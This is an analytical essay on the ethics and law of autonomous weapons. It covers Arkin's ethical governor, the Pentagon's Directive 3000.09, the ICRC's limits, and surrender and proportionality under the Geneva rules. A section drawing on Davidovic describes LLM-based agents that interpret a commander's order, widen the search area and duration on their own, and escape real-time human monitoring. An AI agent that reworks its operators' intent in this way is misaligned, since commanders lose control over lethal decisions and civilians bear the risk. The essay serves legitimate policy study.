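Arkin's standard is that a machine should obey the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would in comparable circumstances, without performing its mission less well. He adds in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that a machine could meet this standard without full human moral faculties. He thinks there might even be a moral duty to use a machine that did.

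The standard depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with. The troops in the Army survey were fighting a counterinsurgency among civilians, a kind of war in which Arkin would not use the machines. It would be fairer to compare the machines with soldiers clearing the same rooms or guarding the same border, whose record may be better. An army can also improve its average by training its troops properly and removing officers who tolerate abuse. The machine should have to outperform both the soldiers the army has now and those it could have at a similar cost.

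A total count of errors doesn't show who suffers from them. Suppose that soldiers kill ten civilians out of panic or revenge, while machines in the same place kill six because they mistake a common farm tool for a weapon. Fewer people die, but farmers may be in more danger than before. This matters to Simpson and Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons because they could redistribute risk fairly. A flaw in one machine is also likely to be present in every copy, although engineers who find the flaw can correct it in all of them, which nobody can do with soldiers.

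Sparrow doubts that the conduct of ordinary soldiers is the right standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse this by pointing out that other troops kill three. Soldiers are free not to do such things, so he thinks we may demand perfect compliance from them, even though they seldom achieve it. In his view, using a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

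But generals also send young soldiers into battle knowing that some of them will commit crimes, and few people blame the generals if they trained and supervised those soldiers well. A similar test for machines would require the army to have done everything it reasonably could to prevent mistakes. This is stricter than requiring machines to do better than the average soldier, but it does not require perfection.

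Defenders sometimes appeal to what civilians would choose. Sparrow cites Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two threats have not consented to either. He is right about consent, but their preference is still some evidence of which threat they expect to harm them less.

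### Sparing one's own troops

Bradley Strawser's 2010 argument concerns the soldiers whom a machine would replace. His principle of unnecessary risk is, roughly, that an army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to a risk of death that it could avoid while still completing the mission. He concluded that armies ought to replace piloted aircraft with drones wherever they would lose no significant capability. He did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thought the principled objections to them were strong enough to override it. He later co-wrote one of those objections, the argument about killing for the right reasons.

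In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that armies should spare soldiers unnecessary psychological and moral risks as well as physical ones. A drone pilot in Nevada is about as physically safe as a soldier can be, but can still suffer from depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Riesen thinks that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average human-operated system, armies would have a strong reason to use it, even if it was no better at avoiding harm to civilians.

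Riesen uses "moral risk" to mean the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. One young pilot might now bear that blame, whereas the designers, testers and regulators of an autonomous weapon would share it. He thinks guilt is like pain, in that it is worse for one person to feel a hundred units than for a hundred people to feel one unit each. He accepts that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot careless, but points out that it cannot change how a machine behaves.

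Dividing the blame can, however, change how the people who build and use the machine behave. An engineer who expects a hundredth of the blame has less reason to insist on another month of testing. Some of the distress that Riesen wants to prevent may also make people reluctant to kill. If an army removes that distress without adding another restraint, it may spare its soldiers but put the people they attack in more danger.

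Riesen's more attractive argument is that robots could spare people on the other side. Soldiers can seldom use non-lethal force without putting themselves in danger, whereas an army can accept the loss of a robot. He cites John Canning's hope for a "dream machine" that would target weapons and leave the people holding them alive. Such a machine would greatly benefit civilians who keep guns for protection, but Riesen admits that remotely controlled machines could offer the same benefit.

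Sparrow worries that governments will start more wars if they can fight without risking their troops. Riesen replies that the same is true of any technology that makes fighting safer, and that the size of the effect is a question of fact. This is a fair reply to critics who single out autonomous weapons, but it does not show that the effect is small. The principle of unnecessary risk applies only to just wars, and governments on both sides usually claim that their war is just.

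### Systems that learn virtuous conduct

Don Howard, in Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, accepts Arkin's claim that machines need only outperform the average soldier, and also accepts that no list of rules can cover everything that happens on a battlefield. He and his colleagues want to supplement the governor's rules with machine learning, so that a system develops habits of moral response much as children do. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses.

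Arkin objects that learning turns the machine into a "black box". An operator could not reliably predict what it would do, and nobody could reconstruct a justification for its choices, which Arkin considers a minimum requirement. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and rationalise their moral choices when pressed to justify them, so he asks why robots should have to do better. One reason is that an army needs to find out why a weapon failed before the other copies fail in the same way. A plausible story made up afterwards would not help investigators and could mislead them.

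Others have asked whose morality the system should learn. Howard answers that states have already agreed on a standard for war, the Geneva Conventions. But if the law is the standard, the system may learn only to follow rules more flexibly than the governor does. Virtue was supposed to supply what the rules leave out, such as the Rangers' decision to spare the girl with the goats.

### What emotion helps people notice

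Arkin treats emotion in battle mainly as a source of error, but it may also help people notice what matters morally. Sparrow argues that rules may distinguish murder from other killing but cannot explain why murder is a great evil, because that depends on a wider network of moral and emotional responses. A soldier who dreads hurting a child may notice small sandals outside a door and stop to ask who is inside, even without a rule about sandals. The governor checks only the kinds of fact its designers thought to include.

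In another of Arkin's simulations, enemy soldiers had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The result was humane, but the governor did not take the funeral into account. If the soldiers had buried their friend in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied, and they might well have been lawful targets. Many people would still hesitate to bomb a burial, which would give them time to ask whether they should.

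Defenders can reply that feelings direct attention unevenly. The soldier who notices the sandals may feel nothing for people he has learned to despise. In the Blog of the APA, Riesen adds that a weapon doesn't need humanlike judgement because it can apply judgements that people made beforehand, and that only testing can show how reliably it does so. Arkin's laboratory built a component that draws on moral emotions such as guilt to change a robot's behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. Simulated guilt might keep a machine from repeating a mistake, but it would not help the machine notice the sandals the first time. Arkin could accept this limitation, since his standard allows a machine to do worse in some situations if it does better overall.

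### Mercy and unlawful orders

The governor's design shows how removing cruelty also removes mercy. It requires an obligation to attack, so it would never let a weapon kill for pleasure. But it permits an attack whenever an obligation applies, no prohibition applies and the expected harm is within the limit. It has no step for sparing someone whom the weapon may lawfully kill, and Leveringhaus wants to preserve the freedom to do that.

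Defenders have a stronger reply on unlawful orders. A frightened soldier may obey such an order, while a working governor would veto the forbidden attack every time. In his Dakota Digital Academy essay, Howard discusses the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone of Arkin's design would have warned the operator of a possible war crime and would not have fired unless a human overrode it. This is true only if someone had loaded the right coordinates or the drone had recognised the hospital's markings.

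The same warning could also help a human crew. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin mentions ethical advisory systems for soldiers. If a person had to decide to fire and the governor could only veto the shot, the governor could block a shot the person had chosen, and the person could still hold fire out of mercy. This would be slower and would need someone on the spot or a working radio link, but it would keep the most appealing part of Arkin's design without requiring an autonomous weapon.

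A veto's value also depends on who controls the software. Arkin's design requires two-key permission to change the stored laws of war, and it would send military lawyers a message for review after the event. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that this would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. These safeguards could work well in an army that wants to obey the law. Howard admits that another army could make "fire" the default. If a government orders a massacre, some soldiers may refuse or tell a journalist, but machines with altered rules would all carry it out. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, and refers readers to his other writings for an answer.

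Howard's remedy is for states to demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests and certify that the weapons comply with the law, as part of their existing duty to review new weapons. This might restrain a careless government, but it would do little to stop a murderous one, because each state would certify its own weapons.

### Arkin's support for a moratorium

Arkin does not think the machines are ready. In 2013 he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium, and in 2015 he backed a halt to development and deployment until the technology could reduce civilian casualties. He considered a ban premature, but was not opposed to one if reducing casualties proved impossible. In his 2017 paper for UNODA, he described ethical autonomy as in the very early stages of basic research and probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

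A halt to development is hard to reconcile with his wish to find out what the machines can do, since somebody has to build and test them first. He also calls for a robust research programme, so he presumably wants to allow research and delay the weapons. His argument gives governments a reason to fund that research, but it does not justify deploying a weapon before anyone has shown that it harms fewer civilians than the soldiers it would replace.

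## The view that a commander's judgement in advance can be enough

Arkin tried to build something like judgement into the weapon. Many governments and military lawyers think this is unnecessary because people make the judgements before the weapon is launched. Engineers choose which kinds of object it can recognise, and testers measure how often it misidentifies them. Senior officials decide whether the armed forces may have it, and a commander releases it in a particular place for a particular purpose. On this view, if these people do their work properly, the weapon needs no moral sense of its own, just as a torpedo needs none.

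Soldiers have long relied on judgement in advance. An artillery officer who shells a crossroads ten kilometres away has to judge the target before she fires, and she cannot call the shell back. But the shell lands within a minute or so, at roughly the place she chose. An autonomous weapon may strike an hour after launch, at a target its sensors picked out. The view is plausible only if the commander's judgement still applies to what the weapon does after that delay.

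### The American directive

The United States has made a version of this view official policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version from a Washington research institute, points out that the directive never used the phrase "human in the loop".

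The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the setting, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts. Switching on a gun that defends a ship against missiles takes less judgement than releasing a weapon near a town. But the directive sets no minimum, so it is hard to show that any weapon falls below the appropriate level.

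The procedural requirements are more definite. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to see what it is doing and know how to switch off its functions. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces receive them. A weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially.

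Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need the senior review if they attack only objects ("materiel targets"), but similar weapons that select people as targets do. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, although the ICRC counts some of them as autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

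Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the review is. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through it. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these made the procedure clearer but imposed no major new limits. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any specific weapon.

As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has updated the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline fell in early September, and an opinion article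 published that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, treated the update as still to come.

Other decisions suggest that the Pentagon wants more autonomy soon. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that envisages AI starting an action while a person monitors it, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that officials want it to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

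Faster adoption gives the people who are supposed to judge in advance less time to do so, and some of them already seem stretched. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not align with the department's guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

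Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The guidelines are also separate from the directive and less binding. But if people exercise much of the moral judgement during testing, careless testing is a moral failure as well as a technical one. The commander cannot correct that failure at launch, because she relies on the test results to know what she is releasing.

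The commander is nonetheless likely to take the blame. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's Council on Foreign Relations assessment of the June memorandum, Trump placed accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. Horowitz had been the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision. Holding commanders responsible fits the idea that they do the judging, but it is fair only if they could have known how the weapon would behave.

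### The case that existing law is enough

The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher have argued that the existing laws of war can govern autonomous weapons without a special ban. Those laws bind the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use. On this account, the legality of a weapon is separate from the legality of a particular use of it. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus is not unlawful in itself, because a commander could lawfully release it over a desert where there are no civilians. Releasing it over a city would break the existing rule of distinction, so no new treaty is needed to prohibit that use.

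Proportionality can work in a similar way, because the rule concerns expected harm and expected advantage, which people can judge beforehand. A commander can estimate how many civilians might be near the target, decide how much harm the target would justify, and restrict the weapon to places and times where the harm should stay below that level. The machine then applies her limit and does not have to weigh harm against advantage.

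This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous attack must be unlawful, but a weaker reason to leave the law unchanged. The general rules set out what a commander must achieve, but they don't specify whether six hours is too long to leave a weapon searching, or whether fifty square kilometres is too large an area. Two careful officers could disagree, and the officer who decides is usually the one who wants the target destroyed. Anti-personnel mines raised the same problem. The rule of distinction already protected civilians from them, but many states still agreed to ban them because a farmer could step on a mine years after a soldier had laid it for a lawful purpose.

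The duty to call off an unlawful attack is also hard to meet if the weapon is out of contact, because there may be nobody who can tell that anything has changed.

### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is a small, expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. In an invented example, a commander releases one over a valley. For up to forty minutes, it may attack any armoured vehicle it finds within a rectangle four kilometres by five, and nobody will confirm the target. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and lands.

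| What the commander knows at launch | What may change before the strike |
|---|---|
| Scouts saw three enemy armoured vehicles in the valley twenty minutes ago. | The vehicles may have left, or her own side's vehicles may have arrived. |
| The villagers fled two days ago. | A family may drive back to fetch its animals. |
| In tests, the munition mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. | Smoke, mud or a tarpaulin may make mistakes more common. |
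| The enemy is preparing to attack her troops tonight. | The enemy may retreat, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. |
| There is no hospital or shelter in the valley. | Medics may set up an aid post beside a parked vehicle. |
| The radio link works, so she can recall the munition. | The enemy may jam the link. |

Her judgement covers the strike if she has good reason to think that the attack would still be lawful and justified whatever is reasonably likely to happen in the valley during those forty minutes. She does not have to predict which of these things will happen. A single family might return, and she may decide that the risk to it is small enough to accept. If she has heard that hundreds of villagers are on their way home, she can no longer rely on her earlier belief that the valley is empty.

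Shortening the time limit more than proportionally reduces the land a commander must know about. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in forty minutes, so anything within that distance of the rectangle at launch could be inside it before the munition lands. If P is the rectangle's perimeter and d is the distance a vehicle can cover, the surrounding land from which it could come has an area of Pd + πd². Here that is about 1,600 square kilometres. With a limit of ten minutes, d falls to 5 kilometres and the area to about 170 square kilometres, roughly a tenth of the land for a quarter of the time. Real roads and hills would change the figures, but the pattern would be similar.

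The same weapon could also be acceptable in one place and reckless a few kilometres away, and on this point the arithmetic supports Schmitt and Thurnher. A munition that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones would make no such mistakes in a valley with no civilian traffic. On a road that carries 150 civilian vehicles in forty minutes, it would make about three, as many as there are enemy vehicles in the example. If the munition came across all the vehicles in random order, the first one it attacked would be about as likely to be civilian as military.

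Just Security describes a harder variation. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drones were arguably semi-autonomous at launch, because people had chosen the formation as the target. Once they start looking for stray tanks, they come closer to selecting targets themselves, although nobody has changed their software. If the resulting attack is unlawful, it is uncertain how far the officer who approved the original target is responsible.

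The directive's requirement to break off or get input from an operator would help in some of these cases. A munition can easily detect that forty minutes have passed or that it has crossed a boundary. It can also detect that it has lost its radio link, in which case it cannot reach an operator and should break off. But it has no simple way to detect that the enemy has given up tonight's attack, so the commander's reason for the strike may disappear while every condition she set is still met.

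### The limits that the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC accepts that judgement in advance can be enough for some attacks. In its 2021 position it called on states to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to limit the others. The limits would restrict the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, allow use only where civilians are absent, and require that a person can step in or switch the weapon off. In the valley, each of these limits would remove some of the possibilities in the table's right-hand column or give the commander a chance to respond to them.

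The ICRC does not accept judgement in advance for attacks on people. In a working paper for the CCW expert group's last session, which began at the end of August, it recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, 2026). It also wants a rule restricting the remaining weapons to attacks on objects that are military by nature, and it urged states to begin treaty negotiations in 2027.

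A judgement about an object usually stays true for longer than a judgement about a person. An armoured vehicle in the valley at launch will still be an armoured vehicle forty minutes later. If the commander had set the munition to look for armed men instead, she would have needed to know what each man would be doing when it found him. A fighter may surrender, and a farmer may be carrying a rifle to protect his sheep. The girl with the goats may have become a target when she used her radio and stopped being one when she went home. A target profile can describe someone's shape, heat or equipment, but the legal judgement depends on conduct, which no one can settle in advance for people they have not identified.

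Supporters of autonomous weapons can give the example of a trench full of uniformed soldiers with no civilians for miles. Those soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Artillery routinely kills such soldiers without anyone checking whether they are wounded or surrendering. If a commander sent an autonomous munition to search that trench for five minutes, the commander's judgement would be about as reliable as the gunner's, and the munition might kill fewer people than a barrage.

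This is a serious difficulty for the ICRC, because its argument about changing status does not cover every case that its ban would. The ICRC also gives ethical reasons for the ban, which resemble the objections of Heyns and Asaro. A more practical defence is that a weapon able to find men in a trench can also find them in a street, and a commander under pressure may persuade herself that the street is nearly empty. A flat ban would not leave that judgement to her, and lawyers and other states could check compliance more easily. But it would also prohibit some attacks that might otherwise have been lawful, and even comparatively humane.

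### Crewed vehicles and civilian trucks

Under the laws of war, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature because it is built for fighting. A bridge may qualify by location if an army needs to cross it. A hotel qualifies by purpose if the enemy intends to turn it into a barracks, and by use once the troops have moved in. In every case, destroying the object must also offer a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that qualify by nature, because an object's nature seldom changes during an attack, while its use can change within minutes.

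Tanks have crews, so a weapon that attacks tanks will kill people. The word "directly" in the ICRC's recommended ban appears to allow this, since the weapon targets the tank and the crew die because they are inside it. Treating the two cases differently makes more sense as a rule about what a commander can know than as a way to protect soldiers' dignity. A commander can be fairly sure that a tank is a military object without knowing anything about the people in it. If the ban were meant to protect dignity, it would be odd to forbid a machine to kill a man on foot but allow it to kill four men in a vehicle.

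Even then, the commander cannot be certain that attacking the tank will be lawful. The crew may have hung out a white sheet to surrender, or they may have abandoned the tank and local children may be playing on it. A munition that recognises only the tank would attack in either case. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature therefore reduces the need for limits on time and place but does not remove it.

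The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people is harder to maintain with smaller vehicles. A soldier on an army motorcycle is hardly better protected than a soldier on foot, and a munition that targets army motorcycles in practice targets their riders. A designer could go further and name the rifle as the target. Canning's imagined machine would destroy the rifle and leave its owner alive, but a cruder one would kill him, and its maker could still claim that the target was an object. To prevent this, the ban would have to apply to any weapon whose target profile reliably picks out individual people, whatever the manufacturer calls the target.

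If the enemy hires civilian lorries to carry shells to its guns, each lorry is a military objective by use while it is carrying them, and a drone pilot who has watched the loading may lawfully attack it. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not. This seems right, because from above the lorry looks the same as one carrying flour, and by the afternoon it may be carrying flour itself. The army could still attack it, as long as a person had identified that particular lorry.

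Restricting autonomous attack to army vehicles would give an enemy a reason to move its supplies in civilian ones, which would put every civilian driver on the road in more danger from pilots and gunners. The restriction would also be hard to apply to trucks, because many armies buy the same models as haulage firms and later sell them. An army truck may therefore be military by nature and still be indistinguishable from a builder's. A sensor can apply the legal category "military by nature" only where military objects look or behave unlike anything civilians own, which is much less true of trucks than of tanks, artillery and incoming missiles.

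### When a machine interprets the order

In the valley, the commander expressed her judgement through specific settings: armoured vehicles, a rectangle and forty minutes. Newer software may let her give an order in ordinary language and have a machine choose the settings. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this would move much of the judgement from the commander to the machine, even if a person remained formally in charge.

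She writes about AI agents built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Such an agent receives a goal, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases or sensors, and keeps trying until its own checks indicate that it has achieved the goal. She focuses on agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations. She illustrates their appeal with a commander who believes one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells the agent to find out which. Older software could look only for what people had programmed or trained it to find. The agent could detect that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give its best guess with reasons.

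Davidovic thinks the features that make the agents useful also displace the commander. An agent takes the initiative, so it decides when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. If it remembers that tree shade once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, it may accept a weaker match next time. It interprets messy and conflicting reports, often in ways that nobody can retrace. It breaks a broad order into smaller goals and rearranges them as conditions change, and so reworks what the commander intended. Because its memory keeps growing, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to its supervisor.

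She proposes a modest minimum for human judgement, which is that a person's judgement should be among the main things that explain and justify why a weapon struck one target and not another. The original valley example meets this minimum. The munition attacked an armoured vehicle in that rectangle because the commander had decided that armoured vehicles there were worth destroying. Now suppose the commander tells an agent to stop the enemy reaching her troops before morning. The agent concludes from intercepted calls that the attackers will arrive in pickup trucks, draws a larger area and sends the munition out for three hours. Her order explains why there was an attack, but very little about why the munition hit a particular pickup.

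Davidovic considers the reply that people already exercised their judgement when they built and tested the agent. She agrees that a human need not make every decision, but argues that at some point the original intention is too far removed from the result to make the weapon safer or show who is responsible. She doubts that real-time monitoring would solve this, because nobody could follow so many small decisions at that speed. The person monitoring would need another AI tool, which would itself have to do some interpreting.

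Her argument may be too broad, because human subordinates interpret orders as well. A general who tells a colonel to hold a town does not choose each position, and good armies encourage officers to use their initiative. Few people think the general's judgement has therefore disappeared. But the colonel, as Asaro argued about delegation, is himself a responsible person. The problem with an agent is that no other person takes up the part of the judgement that the commander hands over, not that the agent interprets orders.

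It is also uncertain how widely armed forces use such agents. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management software, runs on one. But she cites an American strategy from January 2026 that calls for AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a statement quoted by NDTV that the department was building a network of AI agents while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

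Directive 3000.09 may not suit agents that plan attacks, because it covers weapon systems and such an agent may not count as one. Just Security finds it unclear where these agents fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring it under the rules for weapons.

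For a single munition, a simpler safeguard would be for the agent to translate the commander's order into settings and show them to her before launch. She could then reject the pickups, shrink the area or shorten the time. That would restore most of the judgement she exercised in the original example, provided the agent could not change the settings afterwards. She would also need time to think about them and a source of information about the valley other than the agent that proposed the attack.

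## What the laws of war require a decision-maker to understand

The same legal rules apply to a strike whether a commander judges it before launch or leaves part of the judgement to a machine. Someone or something has to know the facts on which those rules depend. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) pairs most of the articles it relies on with rules of customary law, which bind even states that never joined the treaty. Some of the rules depend largely on measurements, such as how far a blast will reach, while others depend on what people are doing and why, or on how much weight to give a life.

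### Fighters, civilians and doubt

Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. Article 50 defines civilians, roughly, as everyone outside the armed forces, and adds that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. The ICRC says the attacker must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack" in the particular situation. A machine's confidence score usually measures something narrower. Suppose a camera system reports 99% confidence that a man in a market town is carrying a rifle. Five of every hundred men in the town are enemy fighters out of uniform, and all five carry rifles. Of the other ninety-five, twenty carry rifles to guard their shops or follow local custom. Only five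 of the twenty-five armed men are fighters, so the man is four times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, however good the camera is. In a front-line trench, the same image would leave very little doubt that he was a fighter.

Correctly identifying someone as a soldier may not be enough to justify an attack. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow points out that peacekeepers or neutral troops may be in the area, and that a foreign warship may have permission to pass through another state's waters. A weapon could identify the ship correctly and still be wrong to attack it. Avoiding that mistake would require political information that no sensor on the scene could supply.

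### When a civilian takes part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection if they take a "direct part in hostilities", but Article 51 does not define the phrase. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation.

The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. Whether it is likely to do so depends on the circumstances. Cutting a telephone cable harms an army if its headquarters uses the line, but not if the line serves only a bakery.

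The harm must also follow directly from the act, or from a military operation of which the act is an integral part. The guidance contrasts a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front with one who drives it from a factory to a port. Only the first driver is taking a direct part. The lorry is a military objective on both journeys, but an attacker must count the second driver's death as civilian harm. The lorries and their cargo may look identical, so an observer has to know how each journey fits into a military operation.

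Finally, the act must be designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever his motive, but he stays protected if he wants to sell the weapons for his own profit, and becomes a lawful target for as long as his participation lasts if he is stealing them to help the enemy.

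This last condition concerns the purpose of the act, not what the person feels about the war. A driver who does not know there is a bomb hidden in his van therefore keeps his protection. The call made by the girl with the goats probably met all three conditions if she was telling fighters where to find the Rangers so that they could attack, but it did not if she was telling her grandfather that strangers had frightened the animals. To be certain, the men would have needed to know what she said, who was listening and what the listeners would do next.

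The guidance is not a treaty, and governments and lawyers dispute parts of it. A different test might classify the two lorry drivers differently. But any workable test would have to distinguish the profiteer from the saboteur, and that requires some understanding of purpose.

### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat (out of the fight), as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Anyone who surrenders must make the intention clear. The article also covers a person whose condition "should be recognized", so failing to notice a surrender does not always excuse an attacker.

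*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) examines why surrender is hard for a machine to recognise. Sparrow writes about ethics and leaves legal questions to lawyers, but the difficulties he describes bear on Article 41. He assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can find enemy soldiers, perhaps by looking for a human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. The weapon would still have to work out what each soldier was doing, especially whether he had dropped the gun, left cover and put his hands up.

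Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender means recognising several intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, and he intends the enemy to see this. He also intends to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. Surrender resembles a promise in that sincerely giving the signal changes the soldier's status.

Signals of surrender differ between countries and between types of unit. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, among others, interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to talk. Movements are ambiguous too, since a soldier laying down his rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it to his shoulder.

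Soldiers might also pretend to surrender to gain an advantage, which is a form of the war crime called perfidy. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, troops could raise theirs when it arrived and start shooting again once it had gone. If it stopped taking a unit's surrenders at face value after a false one, it would have to judge whether the next was also false, and that one could easily be genuine.

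A machine may also be unable to complete a surrender it has recognised. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt to surrender, the other side's handling of that attempt, and a completed surrender. A flying munition cannot take prisoners, and if no troops are nearby to do so, Sparrow thinks the men who surrendered would be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

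Some people cannot surrender by dropping their weapons. By convention, a tank crew turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine's crew can announce their surrender by underwater telephone, or surface, fly a white flag and go out on deck. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn to recognise such signals. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat. There is also no convention for a man whose rifle is strapped across a broken arm, and an unconscious man gives no signal at all. Similarly, a warship that has lost its guns and needs every sailor to keep it afloat is no longer a threat, but it may look like a working warship on radar.

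One remedy would be to give soldiers an electronic beacon for signalling surrender to autonomous weapons. Sparrow considers this plausible for tanks, ships and aircraft, but not for every soldier in the world, let alone every militia. Beacons would also solve the problem only if the older signals no longer counted, and then a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine.

Sparrow considers three standards for how reliably a machine must recognise surrender: as often as soldiers actually do, as often as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost every time. He does not choose between them. The wording of Article 41 best fits the second standard, because tired and angry troops do not always recognise what they "should", but "should" does not require perfection.

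Sparrow is also undecided about weapons that search for a long time. A torpedo may travel for about forty minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders after launch, he would call its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. He is more troubled by a weapon that may strike months later, because nobody will have checked whether that target has surrendered. Article 40 also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks an army might breach this rule if it sent swarms of weapons that could not recognise surrender or wounds. Sparrow thinks this depends on whether the rule requires commanders to keep surrender possible or only forbids them to set out to prevent it.

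### A strike beside a block of flats

Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against a "concrete and direct military advantage".

In an invented example, an enemy rocket launcher stands in a yard beside a block of flats. It is night, and thirty residents are at home. If nobody destroys the launcher, it will probably kill six soldiers before ground troops reach it. A commander can drop a large bomb or a small one. If either bomb brings down part of the building, about ten residents will die.

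| | Large bomb | Small bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying the launcher | 95% | 70% |
| Soldiers' lives saved, on average | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Chance that part of the building collapses | 40% | 10% |
| Civilian deaths, on average | 4 | 1 |

Everything in the table is an estimate of a fact. Some of the estimates may be badly wrong, for instance if families from the next street are sheltering in the basement. But better intelligence or engineering could improve them, and investigators could check some of them afterwards.

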